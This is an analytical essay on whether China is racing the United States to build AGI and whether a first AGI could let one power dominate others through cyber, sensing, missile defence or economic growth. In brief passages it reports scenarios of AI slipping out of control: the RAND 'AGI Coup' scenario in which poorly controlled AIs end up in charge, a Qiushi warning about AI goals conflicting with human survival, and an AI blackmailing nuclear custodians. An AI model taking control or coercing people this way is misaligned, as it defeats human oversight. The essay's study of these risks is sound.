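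The claim that China is racing to build AGI started with a real document, a 2017 plan by the State Council, China's cabinet, to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

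Companies have since used the story of a race with China to ask for very different things. Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and in the same period Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a Californian bill on safety testing, which it said would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and asked for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules, among other things. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite the race but draw opposite conclusions about chip exports.

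This helps explain why the story spread, but a threat can be real even when people profit from it. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from confrontation, and exaggerated foreign threats. That is a good reason to check the industry's claims against evidence from China.

### What China's plans tell officials to do

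AI Plus, a government initiative from August 2025, is China's most comprehensive plan for AI. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through the economy, and *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes the plan's target as 90% of the economy by 2030.

China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and includes a chapter on computing power. It also states that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed to any particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Writing in the People's Daily, the National Development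 and Reform Commission (China's top economic planning body) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

China has domestic reasons for these priorities. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, and its over-60 population is nearly as large as the entire US population. Robots could make up for some of the missing young workers. But youth unemployment is at 19%, so an AGI that quickly automated office work could anger the people the Communist Party has most reason to worry about.

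The Chinese government uses public plans to instruct local officials and state-owned companies, so the plans are good evidence of what those officials and companies are working towards. They are much weaker evidence about secret work. China built its first atomic bomb in secret, and it would be unlikely to publish plans for a covert AGI project. Plans can also go out of date. The government wrote AI Plus before the models of 2026 showed how quickly AI was improving.

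### What developers and the Party have begun to discuss

The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Some developers have also become interested in recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with American ones in it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

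The same post gives its author's impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect human-level AI but do not take superintelligence as seriously. If so, they might want AGI for the products they could sell, without expecting it to decide which country dominates the world. The post adds that opinions could change quickly.

Views inside the Party may already be changing. On 16 November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and it may reflect only the journal's own view. Even so, it makes Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account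 of sceptical advisers look dated. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has reason both to cooperate on safety and to make sure its rival does not get there first.

VandeHei writes that China and the United States agree that the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades "economically and militarily". If Chinese leaders believe this, they have a strong motive to race. But VandeHei quotes no Chinese official saying this, and most of the article describes a government preoccupied with AI adoption and political control. The official it cites, the spy chief Chen Yixin, warned in September about "cognitive warfare against China" and threats to the country's political system.

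Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. In 2024, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. If Zhu and Yao are right, China's effort to put AI into factories could also bring it closer to AGI, and American analysts who count only data centres would miss that progress.

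### Money, chips and the gap between models

China spends much less than the United States on the kind of AI that American companies expect to lead to AGI. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. The chip production estimates in the table come from David Feith, who supports export controls and gave them to Congress in June, and the other figures come from Transformer and VandeHei.

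| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Planned investment | $650 billion in 2026 (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) | Over $53 billion in three years (Alibaba) |
| Funding for one developer | $13 billion for OpenAI from Microsoft alone | About $2 billion for Zhipu, including its stock-market listing |
| AI chips made in 2026, measured in Nvidia B300s | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000 (Huawei) |
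| New generating capacity over the next five years | Less | Almost six times as much as the United States |

Huawei's output is between 0.9% and 2.3% of the American figure. That is far below the estimate of about a tenth that Patel put to Jensen Huang, perhaps partly because the Huawei figure covers only one Chinese company. Neither estimate includes chips that China buys or smuggles in. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes an April hearing at which John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, called smuggling "a pervasive threat".

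China could not match American spending on chips even if it wanted to, so its low spending does not prove a lack of ambition. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. The state is also funding the AI industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China of a 1 trillion yuan investment (roughly $140 billion). But that money could just as well pay for factory robots, so it does not amount to a programme to build AGI.

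The government's use of its existing chips is more revealing. Transformer reports no concerted move to gather computing power in one place, which it considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI on the American model. If Huawei's 2026 output reached the top of Feith's range, all of it would be enough for one cluster approaching the size of the largest American ones, which Chan says use hundreds of thousands of chips. Building it would leave none of that output for Chinese hospitals, factories and rival developers. As long as the government spreads its chips around, it is putting wide adoption ahead of reaching AGI first.

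Chinese models are nevertheless close behind. VandeHei puts the gap at about half a year, between the four months Mozilla measured for open-weight models and the nine months Ahmed feared. This shows that China can race but is little evidence of whether it intends to. A country that can catch up within months by studying and copying the leader's products may see no point in an expensive attempt to overtake it. But copying would fail in an intelligence explosion if the leader stopped releasing its best models and improved them faster than anyone else could follow. Chinese leaders who expected that would have to decide early whether to race.

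### Secrecy and restrictions on leaving

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI, come from Chinese companies. A government that saw these models as steps towards a decisive weapon would probably not let companies give them away. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing yet that resembles the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

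But China has begun to stop some people and technology from leaving. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that the authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission blocked Meta from buying Manus, a company that makes AI agents. The commission was claiming authority over a company that had already moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, though Zhang (2026) points out that Manus had developed its early code in Beijing and Wuhan.

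These restrictions show that officials consider AI expertise a national asset, but not that they expect AGI. Manus was not a frontier developer, and governments also block foreign purchases of telecoms companies and ports. The Manus decision came weeks before a summit with Trump, so officials may also have wanted a bargaining chip.

### How Beijing steers developers without owning them

The Cairo Review uses the term "state steering" for the Chinese government's influence over private AI companies, which American observers sometimes assume already belong to the state in all but name. Officials can shape what a private developer does through security reviews, data rules, purchases and access to computing power. Developers also have to register their models with the authorities, which gives the government some authority over their release.

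Suppose officials wanted a developer to replace its Nvidia chips with Huawei's. They could delay the registration of its next model, offer it cheap time in a computing centre that uses Huawei chips, and tell state-owned banks to buy only models that run on those chips. The developer would keep its owners and managers but have little choice about its chips.

The government is extending these tools. The agency that oversees the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing power and work together on open-source AI. The Five-Year Plan also provides for state purchases and leasing of computing power, tests of AI models, and a national system to monitor computing capacity and direct its use. The Cairo Review compares the result to an exoskeleton around the industry. It could support private companies, but the government could also use it in an emergency to send computing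 power wherever it wanted.

The Chinese government also has reasons to leave AI companies in private hands. The companies depend on talented engineers who can work elsewhere, on paying customers, and on the freedom to try ideas that officials would not approve. If a state takeover drove away a company's best researchers, the company could lose its lead. A 2025 law to promote private business suggests that Chinese leaders understand this, although they could override the law in a crisis.

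The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider tougher measures in five situations:

- A company becomes indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model contributes to a serious accident, a cyberattack or political unrest.
- War or a severe crisis breaks out, most likely over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
- An American developer crosses a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
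- Developers move too much of their work to foreign data centres or depend too heavily on foreign investors.

Even then, it expects the government to begin with stricter licensing, guaranteed access to models, more Party oversight inside companies and direct control over who gets chips. Formal nationalization would come only if these measures failed. That seems plausible, because with those powers the government could decide what a company built and who used it without running the company itself.

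### Military work in the two countries

Much more is publicly known about American AI developers' military and intelligence work than about Chinese developers'. The Pentagon and US intelligence agencies use American companies' models. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, and press reports suggest that the NSA has used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review finds "no evidence" that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex.

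But China's armed forces do want language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models. A tender shows what a military unit wants to buy but not whether DeepSeek is willing to help. Its willingness may not matter, because anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on a private network. A Chinese army unit could therefore use DeepSeek's models without the company knowing. The Pentagon, by contrast, needs an agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI to use their best models, because those companies don't release the weights.

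Outsiders can also find out more about American AI companies' military work than about Chinese companies'. American companies announce contracts, argue with the Pentagon in public and testify to Congress, while Chinese companies have strong reasons to say nothing about military customers. The evidence supports the claim that American developers' known military work goes deeper, but not the claim that Chinese developers do none.

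If the Chinese government did want a developer's help, the developer probably couldn't refuse for long. Chinese officials call for military AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable", and the Cairo Review takes this to mean that the state has the final say and companies cannot veto particular uses. Chinese analysts see Anthropic's presence at the NSA and its dispute with the Pentagon as proof that the US government will not let a company's values limit national security either.

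### What American chip sales show

The US government does not always behave as if it is racing to build AGI. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. A government that believed computing power would soon decide who ruled the world would probably not sell it to its main rival. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race.

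Some of Trump's advisers defined the race differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Someone with that goal would want Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia. Nvidia's sales to China are therefore stronger evidence that officials doubted AGI was near than that they did not care about beating China. These views predate Trump's declarations of September 2026.

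The US and Chinese governments are more alike in this respect than the word "race" implies. Both countries have companies trying to build AGI, and both governments have put much of their effort into spreading AI, China at home and the US through exports. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress", which Chan lists as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

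### What would show that China had begun to race

No single event would settle the question, because each of the likely signs has a less alarming explanation.

| Sign | Why it would suggest a race | Less alarming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The government gives most of the best chips to one or two laboratories | It would be sacrificing the wide adoption that AI Plus calls for | The laboratories rent the computing power out to many users |
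| Leading developers stop publishing weights | They would be keeping their best work from rivals | They want customers to pay |
| Top researchers stop publishing papers and travelling | They may be working on a secret project | Officials fear that foreign companies will recruit them |
| Party leaders set a date and a budget for AGI | AGI would have become a national goal | Officials have relabelled existing projects to attract money |

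If the Chinese government concentrated AI chips in a few laboratories, that would be the most convincing sign that it is racing to build AGI. China has so few chips that the government would have to sacrifice a lot to fake this. The evidence would be stronger if those laboratories stopped discussing their work publicly at the same time. Keeping model weights secret would be much weaker evidence, because most American developers already do so for commercial reasons.

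American actions could bring about these changes. The Cairo Review gives five conditions for tougher state control, and calls proof that an American developer has crossed a dangerous threshold perhaps the most important. A US company might provide that proof by announcing fully automated AI research, and a state-run American project would be even harder for Beijing to ignore. Chip controls make it harder for China to race, but Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, notes that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a "cornered China" might look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait.

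Official US language can also weaken the people in China who argue for caution. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before a large AI conference opened in Shanghai. The plan's first line described a race for "global dominance", and according to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. If China does start to concentrate its chips, Americans who warned of a race will have the evidence they lacked in 2024, but it will be hard to tell how much their warnings contributed to China's decision.

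## Would the first AGI let one power dominate others?

A country with AGI could completely dominate a nuclear-armed rival only if it neutralised the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival built or stole its own AGI. Even if it could not do this, it might gain a great deal of power over weaker states.

Scholars discussed the idea well before governments took it up. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applied to AI the theory that great powers seek as much power as they can because no higher authority will protect them. If the theory is right, states are unlikely to follow Bostrom's principle, which Tinnirello quotes, of developing superintelligence "only for the benefit of all humanity". In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) considered both a superpower that uses the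 first powerful AI to gain a decisive advantage and a "semi-stable" cold war between two AIs. They suggested that espionage could keep competing AIs close in capability, making a balance of power more likely.

### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, September 2025). Until 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy its cities, but a nuclear-armed country can destroy cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

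Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, in which size and strength count most. He compares confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An American AGI might help sink the Chinese navy, for example, but Chinese leaders who thought their survival was at stake could still threaten Los Angeles.

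To escape this, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could do either. Because nobody can say what a superintelligence could do, he looks for limits it would still face. It could not break the laws of physics, or predict which way an army would attack if its general decided by a private coin toss. It also could not know how well a nuclear first strike would work, because nobody can test one. He adds that people who imagine an AGI without such limits have little reason to race to build it, because they could not trust even their own government with it.

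### Disabling the weapons through cyberattacks

An AI that attacked a nuclear arsenal through its computers would have to find a way into the command system, avoid detection and block every launch order. Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI is already very good at finding ways into computer systems. Nuclear command systems are harder to reach because governments keep much of them off the internet. Fearon expects a threatened country to isolate them more strictly and to check its radio messages against random codes printed on paper.

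Keeping a command system off the internet does not fully protect it. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's centrifuges even though the plant had no internet connection. But a cyberattack would probably disrupt command only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact. Governments can also prepare for losing contact. British missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has wiped out the government.

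Fearon writes that he is "not sure what could be done" about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, and that a country facing such an AI might have bigger problems than its nuclear deterrent.

Cyberattacks could matter more in a war fought without nuclear weapons. If one side could find every intruder in its own networks while shutting down the other's communications, its ships and aircraft would have a large advantage, at least at first. If the two sides had similar abilities, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

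### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To destroy an arsenal physically, an attacker would have to find every missile submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store of bombs, and hit them all at nearly the same time. AI could help find them by picking out faint signals from noisy data and combining readings from many sensors. It could also help invent better sensors. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of superconductors that work at higher temperatures. These would make it more practical to place very sensitive magnetic detectors at sea to pick up a submarine's metal hull. AI has shown some promise in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

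Better sensors would still face physical limits. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, and a hull's magnetic signal falls to about an eighth when the distance doubles. A country would therefore need an enormous number of detectors to cover an ocean, and ships or drones to put them in place.

The attack would also have to be almost perfect. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each launcher.

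Defenders can make the search harder by using decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or moving submarines to large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where enemy ships cannot follow. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer when the defender is trying to deceive it. Geist may be too confident, since computers often find good solutions to particular cases of problems that are intractable in general.

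### Shooting down the missiles

A country that could not destroy its rival's missiles on the ground might try to intercept them. AI could help track incoming warheads, tell them apart from decoys, and run the factories that make interceptors. But a missile defence can fail even when each of its parts works well. Suppose a country faces 300 warheads and fires four interceptors at each, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Each warhead has only a 0.16% chance of getting through, but there is still a 38% chance that at least one will. If the attacker adds ten convincing decoys for each warhead, the defence needs 13,200 interceptors instead of 1,200.

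These figures assume that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. If they all shared a software fault, or the same trick worked on all of them, many more warheads would get through. Nobody could rule this out beforehand, because no country can rehearse a defence against a full nuclear attack.

A nuclear power can also change how it delivers its bombs. It might use missiles that swerve in flight, or put warheads briefly into orbit so that they come down from an unexpected direction. Fearon notes that Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. As a last resort, a country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into enemy cities. Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia, and drug traffickers get large quantities of contraband across well-guarded borders.

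Rivals that responded by hiding bombs in each other's cities, or by letting submarine commanders launch without orders, would be much more likely to start a nuclear war by accident. Fearon accepts that AGI could set off an arms race of this kind, though he thinks deterrence would survive it.

### Mass-produced autonomous weapons

AGI could design better drones, coordinate them in huge swarms and run the factories that build them. But the factories would still need metals, batteries, explosives and chips, and small drones cannot cross the Pacific without ships or aircraft to carry them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that progress in robotics has been relatively slow, so AGI might be able to design weapons long before it could make them in large numbers.

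Drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Fearon guesses that if both sides had AGI, it would favour the defender, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under fire from more accurate weapons. But if only the attacker had it, the defender might not have time to adapt. For instance, AI that improved China's targeting could make American bases in the western Pacific even more vulnerable to missiles in the first days of an attack on Taiwan.

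A drone army could take territory from a nuclear power only if the defender did not value that territory enough to risk a nuclear war over it. If the drones approached the capital, the defender could threaten to use its nuclear weapons even if its army had been defeated.

### Faster economic growth

AGI could also let a country outgrow its rivals. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times the size of the second after a decade. Growth that fast would require AI to do most kinds of work, including physical work, and to have enough electricity, machines and raw materials. The slower country could respond by copying or importing the technology.

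Fearon thinks that even massive growth would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. If he means the ability to conquer that rival, North Korea, which is poor but has nuclear weapons, is evidence for his view. But a rich country can also gain power by buying allies, financing other countries' wars, and setting the terms on which its rivals trade. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 partly because its economy was weak, even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

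### The best reply to Fearon

Fearon considers most of these routes separately, but a country with AGI could combine them. Suppose its rival has 300 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95% of them, cyberattacks stopped half of the rest from launching, and missile defences intercepted 90% of those that did launch, the attacker could expect less than one to arrive on average. No step has to be nearly perfect. Even so, the attacker would have a 53% chance of losing at least one city, and could not be confident in any of the estimates. A cautious leader would not take that risk, but one who expected to be attacked within hours might.

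Fearon expects a threatened country to find countermeasures even if it has no AGI. The stronger reply is that countermeasures take time. Pruet and colleagues consider a case in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but the technology for finding it would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected it to face at the end of its life.

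Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science, and that nobody they interviewed felt able to predict its effects on security. But the example shows why Fearon's argument is more convincing for a lead of a few months than for one of several years. Within months, a country can build decoys and move its launchers more often, but it cannot replace a fleet of submarines. And if its rival's research is ten times faster than its own, each new countermeasure may be out of date by the time it is ready.

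### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that one country gets AGI six months before another, and that AGI makes research ten times faster. In those six months, the leader would do what would ordinarily be five years of research while its rival did half a year's worth, so the leader would gain four and a half years on it.

If the rival's AGI then makes its research ten times faster too, the gap will stop growing unless the leader's AI has improved in the meantime. If the leader's research runs at 20 times the ordinary pace and the rival's at ten times, the leader will gain another five years' worth of ordinary-pace research every six months. This is why an intelligence explosion is so important to the case for racing.

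But AI may not speed up every part of research equally. It can analyse data and write software quickly, but engineers still have to test engines, grow crystals and take ships to sea. In the table, AI is assumed to make some of the work ten times faster and to have no effect on the rest.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed of research | Research done in six months |
|---|---|---|
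| All of it | 10 times the ordinary pace | 5 years' worth |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 2.6 years' worth |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 11 months' worth |

Even a five-year lead is much shorter than the lead of 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner thinks decided the 1991 Gulf War. To gain 20 to 30 years in six months, a country would need research to run at 40 to 60 times the ordinary pace, with every part of the work speeding up equally.

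Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI progress may be gradual, so that a country at capability level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, whereas race advocates often assume that some level would give a country a decisive advantage over anyone at the level below. If progress is gradual, getting AGI first would be worth little unless the leader could get far ahead and stay there.

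### How a lead shrinks

The quickest way for a rival to catch up is to steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. If spies copied the weights two months after the leader got AGI, they would reduce its lead from six months to two. If research ran at ten times the ordinary pace, that lead would be worth 20 months of ordinary research instead of five years. The United States might also steal the model if it were behind. CNAS, the think tank that published Jacob Stokes's report on AGI, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first.

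A country that stole an AGI's weights would still need chips to run them. If China had a tenth of the computing power of the United States, as some estimates quoted earlier suggest, it could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen AGI. Its automated researchers would be as clever as the American ones, but there would be far fewer of them. Pruet and colleagues regard it as an open question whether ten times as much computing power would let a country make discoveries decisively faster. If it would, the United States could keep much of its lead even after a theft.

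Distillation, or training a model on another's answers, is easier than theft. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) considers it a major reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones. He cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard had fallen from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is a poor guide to how well a model could plan a military campaign or design a sensor.

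Elbaum also mentions a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent $600 to teach a model to follow instructions, compared with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the researchers started from Llama, which Meta had already paid to train. A country that relied on distillation would still need a strong model to start from. It would also always be behind, since it could not learn from a model until someone released it. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive use of each important new model for a while before the public gets it, which would delay copying and give the armed forces a head start.

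Open-weight models spread AI further than either method. If the best of them are about four months behind the frontier, any government with enough computers can be about four months behind too, without spies or researchers of its own. Outsiders can also discover a secret without a leak. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a way of sending coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and hid it for years until outside researchers invented it independently. Pruet and colleagues think AI could work out many technical secrets in the same way.

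Slow production may reduce a lead more than any of these. If the leader needs 18 months to build a factory and make its first new weapons, a rival six months behind will have had AGI for a year by then, and could have used that year to prepare a defence. The armed forces must also learn to use the new weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Software needs no factory, so a short lead would probably be worth most in cyberspace.

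### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, yet it did not gain control of the world. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Mao Zedong's armies also won most of the Chinese civil war. The monopoly did not make Stalin accept the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy either.

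One reason was that the United States had few atomic bombs, only nine in 1946 and about 170 in 1949. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the country surrender. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, but President Harry Truman did not follow that advice.

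The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than US officials expected. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within weeks. A government with AGI might make a similar mistake and plan to use an advantage it was about to lose.

The American nuclear monopoly is evidence that having a decisive technology first does not automatically lead to domination, but AGI would differ from the bomb. A country could copy an AGI as many times as its computers allowed, whereas each bomb needed its own supply of uranium or plutonium. AGI might also disable an enemy's forces without killing millions of people, which would remove one of Truman's reasons for restraint. However, the nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the American lead in AI today is only months.

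### What partial hegemony could look like

Even if a nuclear-armed rival survived, the country with the best AGI could dominate much of the world, possibly by controlling cyberspace. It could use its AI to read other governments' messages, keep intruders out of its own networks, and threaten to shut down ports or banks. A rival could protect its most important systems by disconnecting them, but that would make them slower and more expensive to run. The rival could also threaten to retaliate by other means, so the leader would have to avoid anything that might provoke a nuclear response.

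AGI could also let one power dominate countries without nuclear weapons. More than 180 countries have none, though many have a nuclear-armed ally. An AGI-equipped military could probably defeat most of their armies quickly, but governing the countries would be harder. The United States fought for 20 years in Afghanistan with far better technology than the Taliban, which returned to power in 2021. AGI might help an occupier with surveillance. But the threat of conquest would push more countries to build nuclear weapons, which Fearon fears AGI could make easier to get.

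The leader could also gain influence without military force by controlling chips and access to models. For example, if a country's hospitals, tax offices and power companies all depended on American AI, the US government could threaten to cut off access unless the country closed a Chinese naval base. The threat would work only if the country had no good alternative, and a Chinese open-weight model four months behind the American ones might be good enough for a tax office.

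CNAS warns that AGI would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance." To bring dominance, it would have to do specific, valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives.

### An American winner, a Chinese winner or no winner

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible scenarios. The RAND researchers tested their ideas in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and chose the scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

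In "The New '90s", the United States wins the race to AGI and decides who else gets access. The US government takes direct control of AI development because AI has become much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. The name refers to the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal but Russia kept its nuclear weapons, so even this very favourable outcome resembles partial hegemony more than world domination. It also requires a much longer lead than the United States has now, successful export controls, and protection from theft.

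In "Authoritarian Advantage", China wins without invading anyone, by using AGI more widely than any other country. It sells surveillance systems to governments in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and shares computing power with them. Meanwhile, unemployment and disinformation cause so much unrest in the United States that it withdraws from world affairs. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could also give dictators the bad news their subordinates are afraid to report. That assumes the AI would be honest, but a dictator might train it to flatter.

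The remaining scenarios have no clear national winner, apart from one in which a coalition of democracies leads. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI and compete for influence, with drones and automated ships raising the risk of an accidental war. RAND classes this as a gain for America's adversaries, because the United States loses the advantage it has today. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap enough for companies, criminals and terrorists to have their own, and governments lose power to them. Fearon thinks this kind of danger deserves more attention than conquest by a great power. He expects AGI to make it easier for small groups to produce biological and chemical weapons, which would threaten both the United States and China.

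In "The AGI Coup", companies and armies hand over so many decisions to poorly controlled AIs that the AIs end up in charge. Katzke and Futerman argue that an intelligence explosion would make such a loss of control more likely. For that reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an intelligence explosion would give any country a decisive advantage.

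## How far the US government has moved towards control

By December 2026, US intelligence agencies were using frontier models to find weaknesses in computer networks, and officials expected to test the most capable new models before public release. In June the government had made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models for 18 days. But the leading developers were still private companies, and no federal law required them to get permission before releasing a model.

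### The path to nationalization

The Cairo Review expects state control of American AI companies to grow in stages. The first is visibility, in which companies have to report what they are building, disclose their large computing clusters and let officials test their models. The second is conditional permission. If a model is good at hacking, for example, officials might let the company sell it to banks and power companies but not to the public. They might also forbid the company to publish the model's weights.

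In the third stage, operational integration, companies develop versions of their models for classified networks, and the armed forces come to depend on these models. The government directs some of the companies' computing capacity and gives them priority for chips and electricity. It would seriously consider seizing a company only if these measures failed or a crisis broke out.

Four kinds of event could push the government into the third stage or beyond:

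- A model crosses a recognised danger threshold, for instance in hacking or biology, especially if its developer admits that general release would be unsafe.
- Officials find out too late about a major training run or a jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces rely on frontier models so heavily that they demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer.
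- China makes a breakthrough, or a rival appears to have gained an advantage by building frontier models into its military or intelligence systems.

The first has partly happened, since Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public as too dangerous, and the third may have begun.

The government has moved through the stages out of order. It made reporting compulsory in 2023, dropped the requirement in 2025, and blocked a model outright in 2026, while its regular testing scheme was still voluntary.

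| Measure | What control it gives | Who holds it | Binding on companies? | Officials' stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting order, October 2023 | Visibility | Commerce Department | Yes, until January 2025 | Safety and national defence |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Access on the military's terms | Pentagon | Only through contracts | A race in military AI |
| Use of Mythos, by June 2026 | Access | National Security Agency (NSA) | No | Defending US networks and testing attacks on foreign ones |
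| Executive order, 2 June | Early access | NSA, with other agencies | No | Cyberattacks and theft by "adversaries" |
| National security memorandum, 5 June | Assured access, and a veto over changes to models in use | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Only through contracts | An advantage over all adversaries |
| Restriction of Claude Fable 5, 12 to 30 June | Release authority | Commerce Department | Yes | A flaw in its safeguards, and possible use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence |
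| Industry accord, 29 September | Company self-regulation | The companies, with a federal task force following their progress | No | Safety |
| Audit deadlines, 3 December | The same, with dates | The same | No | Safety |

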